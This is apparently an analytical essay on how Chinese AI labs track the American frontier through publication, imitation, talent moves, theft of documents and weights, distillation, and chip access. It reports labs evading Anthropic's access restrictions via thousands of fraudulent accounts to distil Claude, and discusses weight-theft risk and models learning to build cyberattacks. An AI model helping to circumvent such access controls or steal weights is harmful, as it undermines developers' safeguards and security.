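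The evidence is more mixed on whether China's lag is shrinking, and different measures can be used to argue that it is catching up or falling behind. In the British hacking tests, the lag fell between 2025 and July 2026 and has since held steady. Epoch's figure for open-weight models rose from three months to four. Across the 17 public and private benchmarks, the lag was shortest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and had grown by spring 2026.

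One well-designed test could settle much of this. An institute such as UK AISI would write several hundred new tasks in software, science and hacking after the Chinese model was finished, so that no developer could have trained on them. Many of the tasks should take an expert days. The institute would then give them to the Chinese model and every major American model of the past 18 months, with several attempts at each task. It would run the test once with equal token budgets and once with equal dollar budgets. If the Chinese model matched American models from three or four months earlier, the public indices would be about right. If it matched only those from eight or ten months earlier, much of the apparent catching up would be the result of training aimed at the public benchmarks.

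The institute would also need to know when each developer finished training. Anthropic has promised outside evaluators access that could provide these dates for its own models. No Chinese laboratory has made a similar promise, so how long China's best models stay private would remain a guess.

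## What spreads through publication, imitation, people and theft

Chinese developers stay within three to eight months of the American frontier partly through their own research and partly by learning from American work. They can read what American laboratories publish, and they can see from a rival's new product what is possible, even when its maker keeps the method secret. Researchers who change employers take their experience with them, and thieves can take documents or a finished model. The US government can restrict hiring and demand better security, but it cannot stop anyone from seeing that a new kind of model works.

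### Publication

American laboratories once described their best models in detail. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size (175 billion parameters) and listed the sources of its training text. Its technical report on GPT-4, in March 2023, gave test results but left out the model's size, hardware, training data and training method. OpenAI cited competition and safety. Google went on publishing for longer, but in April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was holding back papers on generative AI for six months if it considered them strategic. Chinese laboratories are only about six months behind, so a good follower may have solved the problem independently before such a paper comes out.

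The leading American companies still publish safety research and long documents about what each new model can do. A follower can learn from these what to aim for, but little about how to achieve it.

Chinese laboratories publish more about their methods than American ones do. Chan told the House committee that many of them release open-weight models with detailed technical reports, while most top American models are available only through paid services. A technical report usually explains the model's design, the stages of its training and the techniques that saved compute. Other developers can also examine the models' parameters and experiment with them, though they rarely get the training data.

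One of these methods, DeepSeek Sparse Attention, shows how fast a published idea can spread. Attention determines which earlier parts of a text matter for a language model's next word. Standard attention compares each token with every earlier one, which takes about five billion comparisons for a text of 100,000 tokens. Sparse attention that selects the 2,000 most relevant tokens each time needs only about 200 million, plus some lighter computation to select them. An analyst quoted in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) estimates that Chinese methods of this kind reduce the complexity of the calculation by an order of magnitude. DeepSeek released its first model with sparse attention in September 2025. Z.ai, another Chinese laboratory, had adopted the method by the time Chan testified in April 2026, at most seven months later.

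American laboratories can learn from published work too. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that companies with a lot of compute still follow the academic literature and can copy companies with less, especially when the smaller companies' models are open. They have plenty of Chinese research to read. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* mentions that a member of Alibaba's Qwen team led one of the top papers at a recent AI conference.

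A published method closes the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader. If a method halves the cost of training for everyone, a laboratory with ten times as much compute as its rival keeps that tenfold advantage. Some methods even help the leader more. Epoch AI gives the example of the transformer, which saves more compute the larger the training run. Since American laboratories now keep most of their methods secret and Chinese ones publish theirs, papers about language models may help the leader more than the follower.

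That could change if Chinese companies became more secretive. Epoch AI sees signs that Alibaba is moving towards closed releases. But Baidu moved towards open releases with its ERNIE 4.5 models and cited DeepSeek's success as a reason.

### Knowing that something can be done

Suppose a laboratory has ten promising ideas for a new kind of model, only one of them works, and each takes a month to test. Testing them in random order takes 5.5 months on average. If a rival's product rules out all but two of the ideas, the average falls to 1.5 months. The laboratory also knows that the search will succeed, whereas without the rival's example it might have given up after five failures.

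A breakthrough at one AI laboratory convinces others to put serious effort into the same problem. Epoch AI calls this a "four minute mile" effect. Roger Bannister became the first person to run a mile in under four minutes in May 1954, and a second runner did it 46 days later.

OpenAI's o1 is the best-known case. When OpenAI previewed the model on 12 September 2024, it disclosed three useful things:

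- it had used reinforcement learning to train the model to reason at length before answering;
- the results kept improving with more of this training, and also when the model had longer to think about each problem;
- on a difficult American mathematics contest, the AIME, o1 solved 74% of the problems, compared with 12% for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o.

OpenAI also published a few complete examples of the model's reasoning. It did not explain how it rewarded good reasoning, what problems it trained the model on, or how much compute it used. It showed users only a summary of the reasoning, partly to protect its competitive advantage. This also made the model harder to distil.

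DeepSeek therefore had to find out what to reward. Many researchers outside OpenAI suspected that o1 relied on something elaborate, such as a second model that graded every step or a chess-style search through many possible lines of reasoning. DeepSeek tried both with little success. It got much better results from simple rules that checked whether the final answer was right and whether the reasoning was in the required format.

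DeepSeek also had to find out whether a model needed examples of good reasoning before reinforcement learning could work. It tested this with R1-Zero, which started from an ordinary pre-trained model and saw no such examples. R1-Zero's score on the AIME rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, but its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. DeepSeek first trained R1 on a few thousand readable examples, then alternated between reinforcement learning and further examples. R1 scored 79.8%, about the same as the finished version of o1.

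DeepSeek released a preview of its reasoning model on 20 November 2024, ten weeks after OpenAI announced o1, and released R1 on 20 January 2025, 130 days after the announcement. Moonshot presented its own reasoning model, Kimi k1.5, on the same day as R1. Neither model used step-by-step grading or a search through possible lines of reasoning. That two companies reached similar solutions at the same time suggests that the unpublished details of o1 were not very hard to work out.

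R1 may also have taken less computing to train than o1. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and speculates that training o1 took ten times as many.

The whole effort probably took longer than four months. DeepSeek had published its reinforcement learning method in February 2024, seven months before o1, and journalists had been reporting on a secret reasoning project at OpenAI since November 2023. R1 also matched o1 mainly in mathematics and programming. On the wider set of benchmarks that Cloutier and colleagues used, matching o1-preview took 8.5 months. The basic idea spread quickly, but building an equally good model from it took longer.

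OpenAI kept its recipe secret, but after four months DeepSeek published one that worked about as well, and every other developer could use it. A leader's secret can therefore lose much of its value as soon as one capable follower finds and publishes an alternative.

Something similar had happened in biology with AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which astonished researchers in late 2020. According to Epoch AI, a small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months from limited public information.

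Hacking may be a case of imitation from 2026. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks four months after Claude Mythos Preview, although Anthropic had kept its training method secret. Anthropic's announcement may have encouraged Z.ai to train for this skill. But Z.ai could also have been working on it already, or have learned from other American models, so this is weaker evidence than R1.

Even a follower that understood a new method immediately would need time to use it. Epoch AI assumes that a new training run takes about three months, during which the leader keeps advancing. Three months is also the shortest current estimate of the Chinese lag. Followers also have to run their own experiments. Epoch AI found that MiniMax and Zhipu use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs, which they would not need to do if they could copy what had worked elsewhere.

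### Tacit knowledge and the people who carry it

Some skills, which scholars call tacit knowledge, are hard to learn from a document. As the philosopher Michael Polanyi put it in 1966, "we can know more than we can tell". In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to build a new type of gas laser. None succeeded from published articles alone, and those that succeeded had been in contact with people who already had a working laser.

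Training a large model involves similar skills. When a training run starts to go wrong, an experienced engineer can often tell whether it will recover or should be stopped, at the loss of several days of work. Researchers also learn which small experiments predict how a large model will behave and which are misleading. A company that hires one of these people from a rival can avoid mistakes the rival has already made.

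Schneider and Mittelsteadt, writing in about 2023, thought this mattered less in AI than in manufacturing. They acknowledged that training frontier models involves some "secret sauce", but noted that China had struggled to turn blueprints into commercial jets and had done much better in software, where engineers can build directly on work from around the world. A 2025 study by Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution supports their view. It traced the careers of about 200 researchers named on DeepSeek's papers and found that more than half had never left China to study or work, while about a quarter had spent time at American institutions. DeepSeek may have gained something from that quarter, but most of its researchers had not trained in the United States.

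### How many researchers went back

The best evidence on returning researchers comes from *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment study. It used a random sample of 175 papers from the 2019 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. These papers had 675 authors, 100 of whom had first degrees from Chinese universities and worked or studied at American institutions. By 2025, 87 of the 100 were still at American institutions, 10 had moved to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere.

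This was close to the historical pattern. The New York Times' *A U.S. Secret Weapon in A.I.* cites a Georgetown University study which found that, through 2018, nine out of ten Chinese nationals who completed AI doctorates in the United States stayed for at least five years. Sheehan and Zhuang had reason to expect a lower figure, because many Chinese researchers had since faced visa delays and accusations of spying.

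But a few people can carry a lot of knowledge. Of the ten who moved to China, two founded companies, two took senior positions at large technology companies and five became professors at leading universities. One founder, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and in 2023 started Moonshot, which now makes the best open-weight model in the world. If he had stayed, the share of researchers who remained in the United States would have been 88% instead of 87%, but China might have had one fewer leading laboratory.

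The sample also leaves out researchers who began publishing after 2019, including many who now build frontier models, and it leaves out people at companies that publish little.

Several prominent researchers have moved more recently. Wu Yonghui left Google DeepMind in early 2025 to lead research at Seed, the AI laboratory of TikTok's owner, ByteDance. Yao Shunyu, who had worked on AI agents at OpenAI, joined the Chinese internet company Tencent later that year and became its chief AI scientist.

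Knowledge that reaches one Chinese company can soon reach others when specialists change jobs. ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) reports that nearly 70 specialists left Seed within a year and that roughly 30 of them went to Tencent. The best-paid specialists in China now earn up to 20 million yuan (about $2.8 million) a year. American companies still tend to pay junior researchers more. Epoch AI puts their typical pay at about $350,000 at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

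Money is only one reason Chinese AI talent returns from the United States. 凤凰网's *彭博社：中国人才不再迷恋美国，AI天才们正成群结队回家* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg article, describes an entrepreneur who found that Chinese investors, officials and customers valued his American degrees more than anyone in Silicon Valley would. A researcher who had studied at MIT joined Zhipu because his wife was in China. Shenzhen also offers eligible founders up to a million yuan.

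People also carry knowledge to the United States. Schneider and Mittelsteadt note that Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, got his start in AI at a Chinese company's laboratory in the San Francisco Bay Area. The New York Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) reports that for every 30 Chinese AI researchers working in the United States in 2025, only one researcher in China had made the opposite move.

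### The effect of American immigration policy

China now loses fewer young researchers to the United States than it used to. *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026) describes a study that traced the careers of more than 10,000 of the 25,677 authors at NeurIPS 2025. The study found that 41% worked in China and 34% in the United States, compared with 27% and 46% in 2022. According to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*, nearly 70% of those with Chinese first degrees were still in China, more than double the share in 2019.

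These figures probably understate how much talent the United States has. A researcher who spends a year on a secret training run at OpenAI may publish nothing and so not be counted, while a counterpart at a Chinese laboratory that publishes openly still is. As American companies became more secretive, their share of conference authors would have fallen even if no researchers had moved.

Carnegie China attributes the change partly to more jobs in China's AI industry and partly to tighter American visa rules, especially for Chinese graduate students in science. The Trump administration has also proposed a fee of $103,265 for each new H-1B visa, the main American work visa for skilled foreigners.

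Keeping Chinese researchers out prevents some from learning at American laboratories and taking that knowledge home. But if future arrivals behaved like those in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample, turning away 100 would prevent about 10 from returning to China with American experience and deprive the United States of 87 who would have stayed. Many of the 100 would presumably work for Chinese laboratories instead. In a brief for the Quincy Institute, Simon (2026) likewise argues that Washington has paid too much attention to what China learns from educational exchange and too little to what the United States gains.

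A government could still have good reason to vet the few people with access to a frontier laboratory's most valuable secrets. A broad visa restriction is a poor way to do this, because it keeps out thousands of students who would never see those secrets and does nothing about employees who already work there.

### Stolen documents

The most important court case concerns Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer who joined Google in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he took more than two thousand pages of confidential documents, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The documents described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer. During that time he was discussing a senior job with one Chinese technology company and setting up another. He told potential investors that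 he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding, a former Google engineer, of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Economic espionage requires intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions for lack of evidence but let the theft convictions stand (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The judge found no indication that any of Ding's colleagues in China had links to the government (quoted in MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026).

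In September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay a $2,500 fine and nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. In October the State Department imposed sanctions on his company, the investment firm MiraclePlus and three entities connected with MiraclePlus. The sanctions rely on a 2023 law against the theft of American trade secrets and bar Americans from buying significant stakes in the five, according to VOA's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). Ding is appealing his conviction.

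The case shows that an employee can take valuable material from one of the richest technology companies in the world, but it is much weaker evidence on whether theft has helped China catch up. Ding's lawyer told the jury that Ding never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026). Anyone who did use them would still have needed a factory able to make advanced chips.

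The courts are also slow compared with AI development. More than four years passed between the first thefts and the sentence, long enough for a frontier model to become obsolete. A conviction therefore cannot restore a lead of a few months, though it may deter other employees.

Companies themselves increasingly sue over trade secrets. Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* attributes this to fierce competition for engineers and to the weakness of other legal protection for AI technology. Most of these disputes concern rivals and former employees. Prosecutors, for their part, have mentioned countries other than China. In October 2026 they charged a former OpenAI engineer with secretly recording confidential conversations about the company's technology. Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case* reports that a court kept him in custody after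 prosecutors cited his ties to Saudi Arabia. No court has yet decided whether the accusations are true.

### Stolen weights

A thief who took a model's weights, its trained parameters, would not need to understand how the model was made. The weights also take up little space. Stored at four bits each, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would occupy 1.4 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. If a leading American model is of similar size, the product of years of research and billions of dollars of spending would fit on one too.

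A state that stole the leader's newest model would close the capability gap that day if it had enough chips to run the model. If the laboratory had not yet released the model, the state might have a better one than the public has. It could also remove the safeguards, and the leader might not know about the theft.

Stealing only the weights would not give the thief the means to build the next model. The leader would begin to pull ahead again with its next release, perhaps within a few months, and the thief would have to steal again. This limit weakens as models do more of AI research, since the stolen model could then help design its own successor. Methods are easier to steal than weights in one respect, because an employee can remember an important idea and explain it in a short conversation.

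*Securing AI Model Weights*, published by RAND in 2024, identified 38 ways in which an attacker might obtain a model's weights and proposed five levels of security. The first level would stop amateurs, and the fifth would stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. Laboratories were far from the fifth level at the time, and RAND expected reaching it to take years and require help from governments. Amodei had already said that a state would succeed in stealing Anthropic's weights if it made doing so a top priority.

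Two years later, American companies still cannot keep out a determined state, which is one reason Lifland's group and Parrack give for pacing. Models have also become much better at hacking since 2024, which may help attackers break in but may also help laboratories fix their weaknesses. None of the court cases described above involved the theft of a frontier model's weights. This is only mildly reassuring, because a state that stole weights would have good reason to keep it secret.

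### How much is known about each channel

The table ranks the channels by the quality of the public evidence, from best to worst.

| Channel | What passes | How quickly | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | Methods, designs and, for open-weight models, the parameters | At most 7 months for sparse attention to reach Z.ai | Good, because papers and models have dates |
| People | Tacit knowledge and unpublished ideas | Probably within months of a move | Good on how many people move, poor on what they bring |
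| Imitation | Proof that an approach works | 4 months from o1 to R1, 7 months for AlphaFold 2 | Dates are clear, but causes are uncertain |
| Theft | Documents, ideas or a finished model | At once for weights | Poor, because only detected thefts count |

Of the four channels, theft of weights could change the balance most, although nobody outside the intelligence services can say how likely it is. Imitation probably does more than publication to keep Chinese laboratories close to American ones, now that the American laboratories publish so little about their methods.

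Outsiders also find it hard to tell imitation from theft. A Chinese laboratory that matched an American breakthrough after four months might have solved the problem independently, hired someone who knew the answer, or received stolen documents. If it published only the finished model, outsiders cannot tell which from the dates alone. DeepSeek made its work easier to judge by publishing R1's method, including the approaches that failed.

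## Distillation, and the computing power it cannot replace

A Chinese laboratory can learn a lot from an American model without stealing its weights, by training its own model on the American model's answers. If this is the main reason Chinese models stay within months of American ones, American companies could lengthen the lag by guarding access to their models. Guarding access would make little difference if chips and Chinese laboratories' own research matter more.

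### How distillation works

Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean introduced the term in 2015. In their version, a small "student" model learns from the probabilities that a larger "teacher" gives to every possible answer. A language model gives each candidate i for the next token a score zᵢ, and turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature. Raising it spreads the probabilities more evenly, so that the student learns more from the teacher's less likely choices. Training then adjusts the student's own probabilities qᵢ to make the following quantity as small as possible, which happens when they match the teacher's:

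−Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ

Suppose a teacher model completes "The largest city in Australia is" with Sydney 80% of the time, Melbourne 18% and Canberra 2%. A student model that receives these probabilities learns from one example that Melbourne is a much more plausible answer than Canberra. A paying customer sees only one word, usually "Sydney", and would have to ask about 50 times on average to see "Canberra" once.

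Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI points out in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an essay in his newsletter Interconnects, that American companies do not reveal enough through their paid services for the classic method. What people now call distillation is training on text that a stronger model wrote. The sum above shrinks to a single term, −log q for the token that the teacher actually produced. The work has four steps:

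1. The developer writes many prompts that exercise a skill it wants, such as repairing software.
2. It collects the teacher's replies.
3. It throws out the bad ones, for example by running the code or checking the final answer.
4. It trains the student to predict the remaining replies, token by token.

Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described a small distillation project in November 2024. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. They also warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work. Reuters found the paper in a review of more than 300 Chinese documents, reported in *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026).

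### The parts of training it shortens

A follower saves the most in the training stage where a model imitates good examples, because the teacher model can write the examples. American companies pay engineers, scientists and other experts to produce much of this material, and a follower can get something similar for the price of the teacher's tokens.

The teacher can also help with the other stages. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes developers using a stronger model to write or clean text for pre-training, and to grade another model's work during reinforcement learning. Grading a sum takes no special ability, but judging whether a model has correctly translated a whole program into another programming language takes a very capable grader, which a follower may not have. Distillers can ask the teacher for new practice tasks as well.

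But the follower still has to do the computing. In pre-training, it must run all the text through its own network, however clean the text is. In reinforcement learning, its model must make its own attempts at each task. The model can learn what success looks like from another model's solution, but not which of its own behaviors lead to failure. According to Lambert, generating these attempts takes most of the compute in reinforcement learning.

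DeepSeek trained several small models on answers from its own R1, without any reinforcement learning, and the published results are an unusually clear example of what imitation alone can achieve. Epoch AI compares the results by active parameters, the parameters a model uses for each token.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME (contest mathematics) | MATH (easier mathematics) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
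| R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student came close to R1 in mathematics, but no student matched it on any test. The smallest student kept most of R1's score on the easier mathematics problems but less than half of its score in science. A follower that wants to match everything a frontier model can do therefore needs its own large model, which takes a lot of compute to pre-train.

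### The allegations

Anthropic made the most detailed accusation in February 2026. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, the company accused three Chinese laboratories of evading its access restrictions and holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China.

| Company | Exchanges | Share of total | What Anthropic thinks the company wanted |
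|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 79% | Coding and the use of software tools by agents |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | 21% | Agents, coding, data analysis, computer use and vision |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 1% | Reasoning, grading, and acceptable answers to politically sensitive questions |

Anthropic traced some of the traffic to particular employees. It caught MiniMax before the company had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax switched almost half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

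The White House made a broader accusation on 23 April. In a memorandum, Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, described "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to distill U.S. frontier AI systems", mainly from China. He conceded that the copies do not match the full abilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). The day before, a House committee had approved a bill to create a public list of the companies responsible and authorise sanctions against them (Just Security, *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*).

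In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness", according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). Awareness does not necessarily mean that Beijing ordered the extraction. The agencies also called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

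In July, China's Ministry of Commerce told reporters that the accusations lacked evidence and applied a double standard, since many American companies had distilled Chinese models. In private talks in Chengdu the same month, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no firm commitment, an American official told Reuters.

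Reuters describes distillation as legal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to build competing models. Its review also found that researchers at Alibaba and the delivery company Meituan had published papers on training smaller models with OpenAI's output, which makes a flat denial hard to believe. But these papers do not show how much output from American models went into the flagship models that the agencies care about.

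### How much it matters

An American official told Reuters that US officials think distillation is the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

CNAS argues that distillation has a large effect, based partly on how Chinese AI companies behave. They compete fiercely, so they would be unlikely to put so much effort into getting the output of American models if it did not help. A researcher at Fudan University has said that Chinese AI companies must stop relying on shortcuts. CNAS also notes that China has few businesses like the American ones that sell expert-written training data, so its laboratories may depend on American models instead.

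Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations also thinks distillation lets Chinese companies skip a significant part of an expensive process at almost no cost. In *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, from July, he worries that American companies will struggle to justify spending billions on models that others can copy. But he doubts that the United States can stop the practice. He would make the rest of training as hard as possible by cutting China off from American chips.

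Lambert recommends much the same policy but puts far less weight on distillation. He thinks restricting it completely is nearly impossible and that restricting chips would be much more effective. He accepts that the exchanges Anthropic described could meaningfully improve the later stages of a model's training. But developers can't just train on another model's answers and expect improvement. Researchers have often found that a particular teacher model unexpectedly makes the student model worse, so choosing and mixing the data is a research problem. He also thinks Chinese laboratories have excellent systems for reinforcement learning, which they had to build themselves.

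Kyle Chan's testimony to the House committee fits this account. The savings he described came from the laboratories' own engineering, which got more work out of each chip. DeepSeek's R1-Zero had already shown that a model could learn to reason without examples from a teacher, though its reasoning was less tidy than R1's.

The shortage of Chinese training data can support either side. The blog Interconnected, whose author visited most of China's leading laboratories this year, agrees that the shortage drives companies to distil. One team had tried Chinese data suppliers and found their work poor. But Interconnected argues that new suppliers would soon appear if laboratories needed them, because the business is easy to enter, and that losing access to American models would be a temporary setback. That seems right for ordinary programming and science problems, but it is less convincing for the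 long tasks at the frontier, where even American companies have few people who can write a good solution.

Interconnected expects independent companies such as Moonshot and MiniMax to suffer most, because labs inside Alibaba and ByteDance can draw on their parent companies' data. Alibaba may be a poor example because it is one of the six companies the agencies named and, according to The Next Web, Anthropic has accused it of running the largest campaign against Claude.

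### Epoch AI's estimate and DeepSeek's small share

Epoch AI tries to express the benefit of distillation as a saving in compute. In the experiment with R1's students, the saving depended heavily on the test. Training on R1's answers helped as much as increasing pre-training compute several times over on the science questions, and hundreds of times or more on the easier mathematics. A company that cares about one narrow skill can therefore save an enormous amount of compute.

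The savings look smaller across a wide range of skills. Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute, beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only part of its training, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving. Epoch AI also considers OpenAI's "mini" models, which probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they learned from. People preferred GPT-5's answers to GPT-5 mini's only about 56% of the time, but the mini models do noticeably worse on tasks that require recalling many facts.

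The essay concludes, with little confidence, that distillation probably shrinks a tenfold compute disadvantage several-fold but does not eliminate it. The evidence is thin, since one of these comparisons measures data and another measures parameters, and neither translates directly into compute. Nobody has done better, CNAS explains, because a proper test would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without output from American models. Outsiders have neither the model nor the data, and the training would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

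Anthropic's figures allow a rougher test. If an exchange averages 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, as Lambert assumes, Moonshot and MiniMax together got 150 to 400 billion tokens. DeepSeek used only about 6.4 billion tokens of examples to train R1, according to an Epoch AI estimate quoted by CNAS. Split equally among the three companies, the larger volume would give each about 8 to 21 times as many tokens as that, although CNAS concludes that even a divided volume would exceed R1's examples "by orders of magnitude". The actual shares were unequal, and on Lambert's assumption DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges come to 1.5 to 3.8 billion tokens, fewer than it had used for R1.

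Lambert expected this to have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's V4. The strongest Chinese open-weight models come from Moonshot, which had about a quarter as many exchanges with Claude as MiniMax, and DeepSeek remains one of the country's leading developers. If Claude's answers were what kept Chinese laboratories close to the frontier, MiniMax should be far ahead of the others and DeepSeek far behind.

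This counts against the idea that more distillation simply produces a better model, but it does not show that DeepSeek got little from American models. Anthropic counted only the exchanges with Claude that it detected, and the September advisory accuses DeepSeek of targeting Google's, OpenAI's and xAI's models too. DeepSeek could also have learned from Chinese models that others had distilled from American ones. V4 was about eight months behind in the American government's tests. Most estimates of the lag for Moonshot's Kimi K3 are shorter, as one would expect if distillation helped Moonshot more.

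### Chips as a limit on followers

In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI spent even more. Parrack estimates a smaller gap, with an American laboratory having about 3.5 times as much compute as a leading Chinese counterpart. Epoch AI thinks the gap has not changed much, but could grow over the next two or three years as American companies open data centres with millions of chips.

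A laboratory that is short of chips has to choose between running experiments, training a larger model and serving more customers. Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers when Kimi K3 came out because it was short of compute, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*.

Distillation is partly a way around this shortage. When a laboratory buys an American model's answers, they are generated on American chips, and the laboratory can keep its own chips for training. At an illustrative price of $15 per million tokens, Lambert's 150 to 400 billion tokens would cost about $2 million to $6 million, far less than a large cluster of chips. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that a developer can keep the answer to one expensive query and reuse it repeatedly.

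China's own chips are a partial substitute for Nvidia's. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had failed to complete a training run on Huawei's Ascend chips, even with Huawei engineers helping on site. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Ascend chips to answer users. Training is harder because thousands of chips must exchange results constantly for weeks, and one fault can interrupt them all. A company can spread users' questions over many small groups of chips, so a fault in one group matters less. In February 2026 an American official said DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Nvidia's most advanced chip, according to Chiacu of Reuters.

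Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, argued in July that shutting China out would push it to develop its own technology. Z.ai already had a data centre running only Chinese chips, as The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic’s Fable to build Kimi K3* notes. Nvidia would profit from selling to China, but Huang's argument deserves weight when looking a decade ahead. It is weaker for the next two or three years, because Chinese factories cannot expand that fast.

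The American controls long covered the sale of chips to China but not the renting of chips elsewhere, so a Chinese company could train a model in a Malaysian data centre without moving any hardware. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule against this. Overseas data centres that serve companies from China and several other countries must now identify who is using their chips, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Sellers also need licences to ship advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

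### How Moonshot trained Kimi K3

Moonshot faced both kinds of accusation over Kimi K3. On 22 July, six days after Moonshot announced the model, Kratsios wrote that the company had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop it. He added that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips, which the United States bars from sale to Chinese companies, and had used such chips in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". He published no evidence. Schwartz reported in The Information that the Commerce Department was formally investigating whether companies like Moonshot had access to advanced American chips.

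The dates limit what Fable can have contributed to K3. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 only about five weeks before Moonshot announced K3, and the US government had the model withdrawn for a time in June over security concerns. Pre-training a model of K3's size probably takes months, so Moonshot must have started before it could use Fable. It could have used Fable's answers in the later stages of training, and older Claude models' answers throughout. China's Ministry of Commerce made a similar point when it complained that the US government was ignoring how quickly Chinese releases followed American ones.

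McGuire mentions two other signs of distillation. K3 often identifies itself as Claude, and its style resembles Fable's. The first is weak evidence, because a model can learn the name from the large amount of text on the internet that Claude wrote. The resemblance to Fable in particular would be harder to explain that way, since Fable was so new.

Moonshot's technical report describes much other work. The company replaced most of the model's standard attention with a kind it had designed itself, which needs less compute. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* explains that the company used the saved compute for reinforcement learning in 51 million sandboxes, isolated virtual computers in which the model could attempt tasks. In *Kimi K3*, Lambert concludes that distillation contributed "to a relatively small degree" at most. *On Kimi K3, Its Capabilities and Related Discontents*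 calls the model "somewhat distilled" and says its benchmark scores probably overstate its abilities.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Moonshot trained K3 on Claude's answers in programming and general knowledge, but could not get any on advanced hacking because Anthropic blocks such requests. This would explain K3's poor results in hacking, but so would a decision by Moonshot to spend little on teaching it to hack. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 learned to build complete attacks within weeks of K3's release, which suggests that a Chinese laboratory can develop the skill even though American companies try to withhold it.

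If Kratsios is right about Thailand, K3 is also only weak evidence that a follower can do without American chips, because Moonshot would have needed both its own engineering and hardware it was not supposed to have.

### What better efficiency does for each side

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), by Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, describes two effects of getting a better model from the same amount of compute. The access effect is that more developers can afford to reach a level of capability that used to be out of reach. The performance effect is that every developer can build a better model with the compute it already has. Brookings and others overlooked the performance effect when they took DeepSeek's success as a sign that efficient methods could make up for missing chips.

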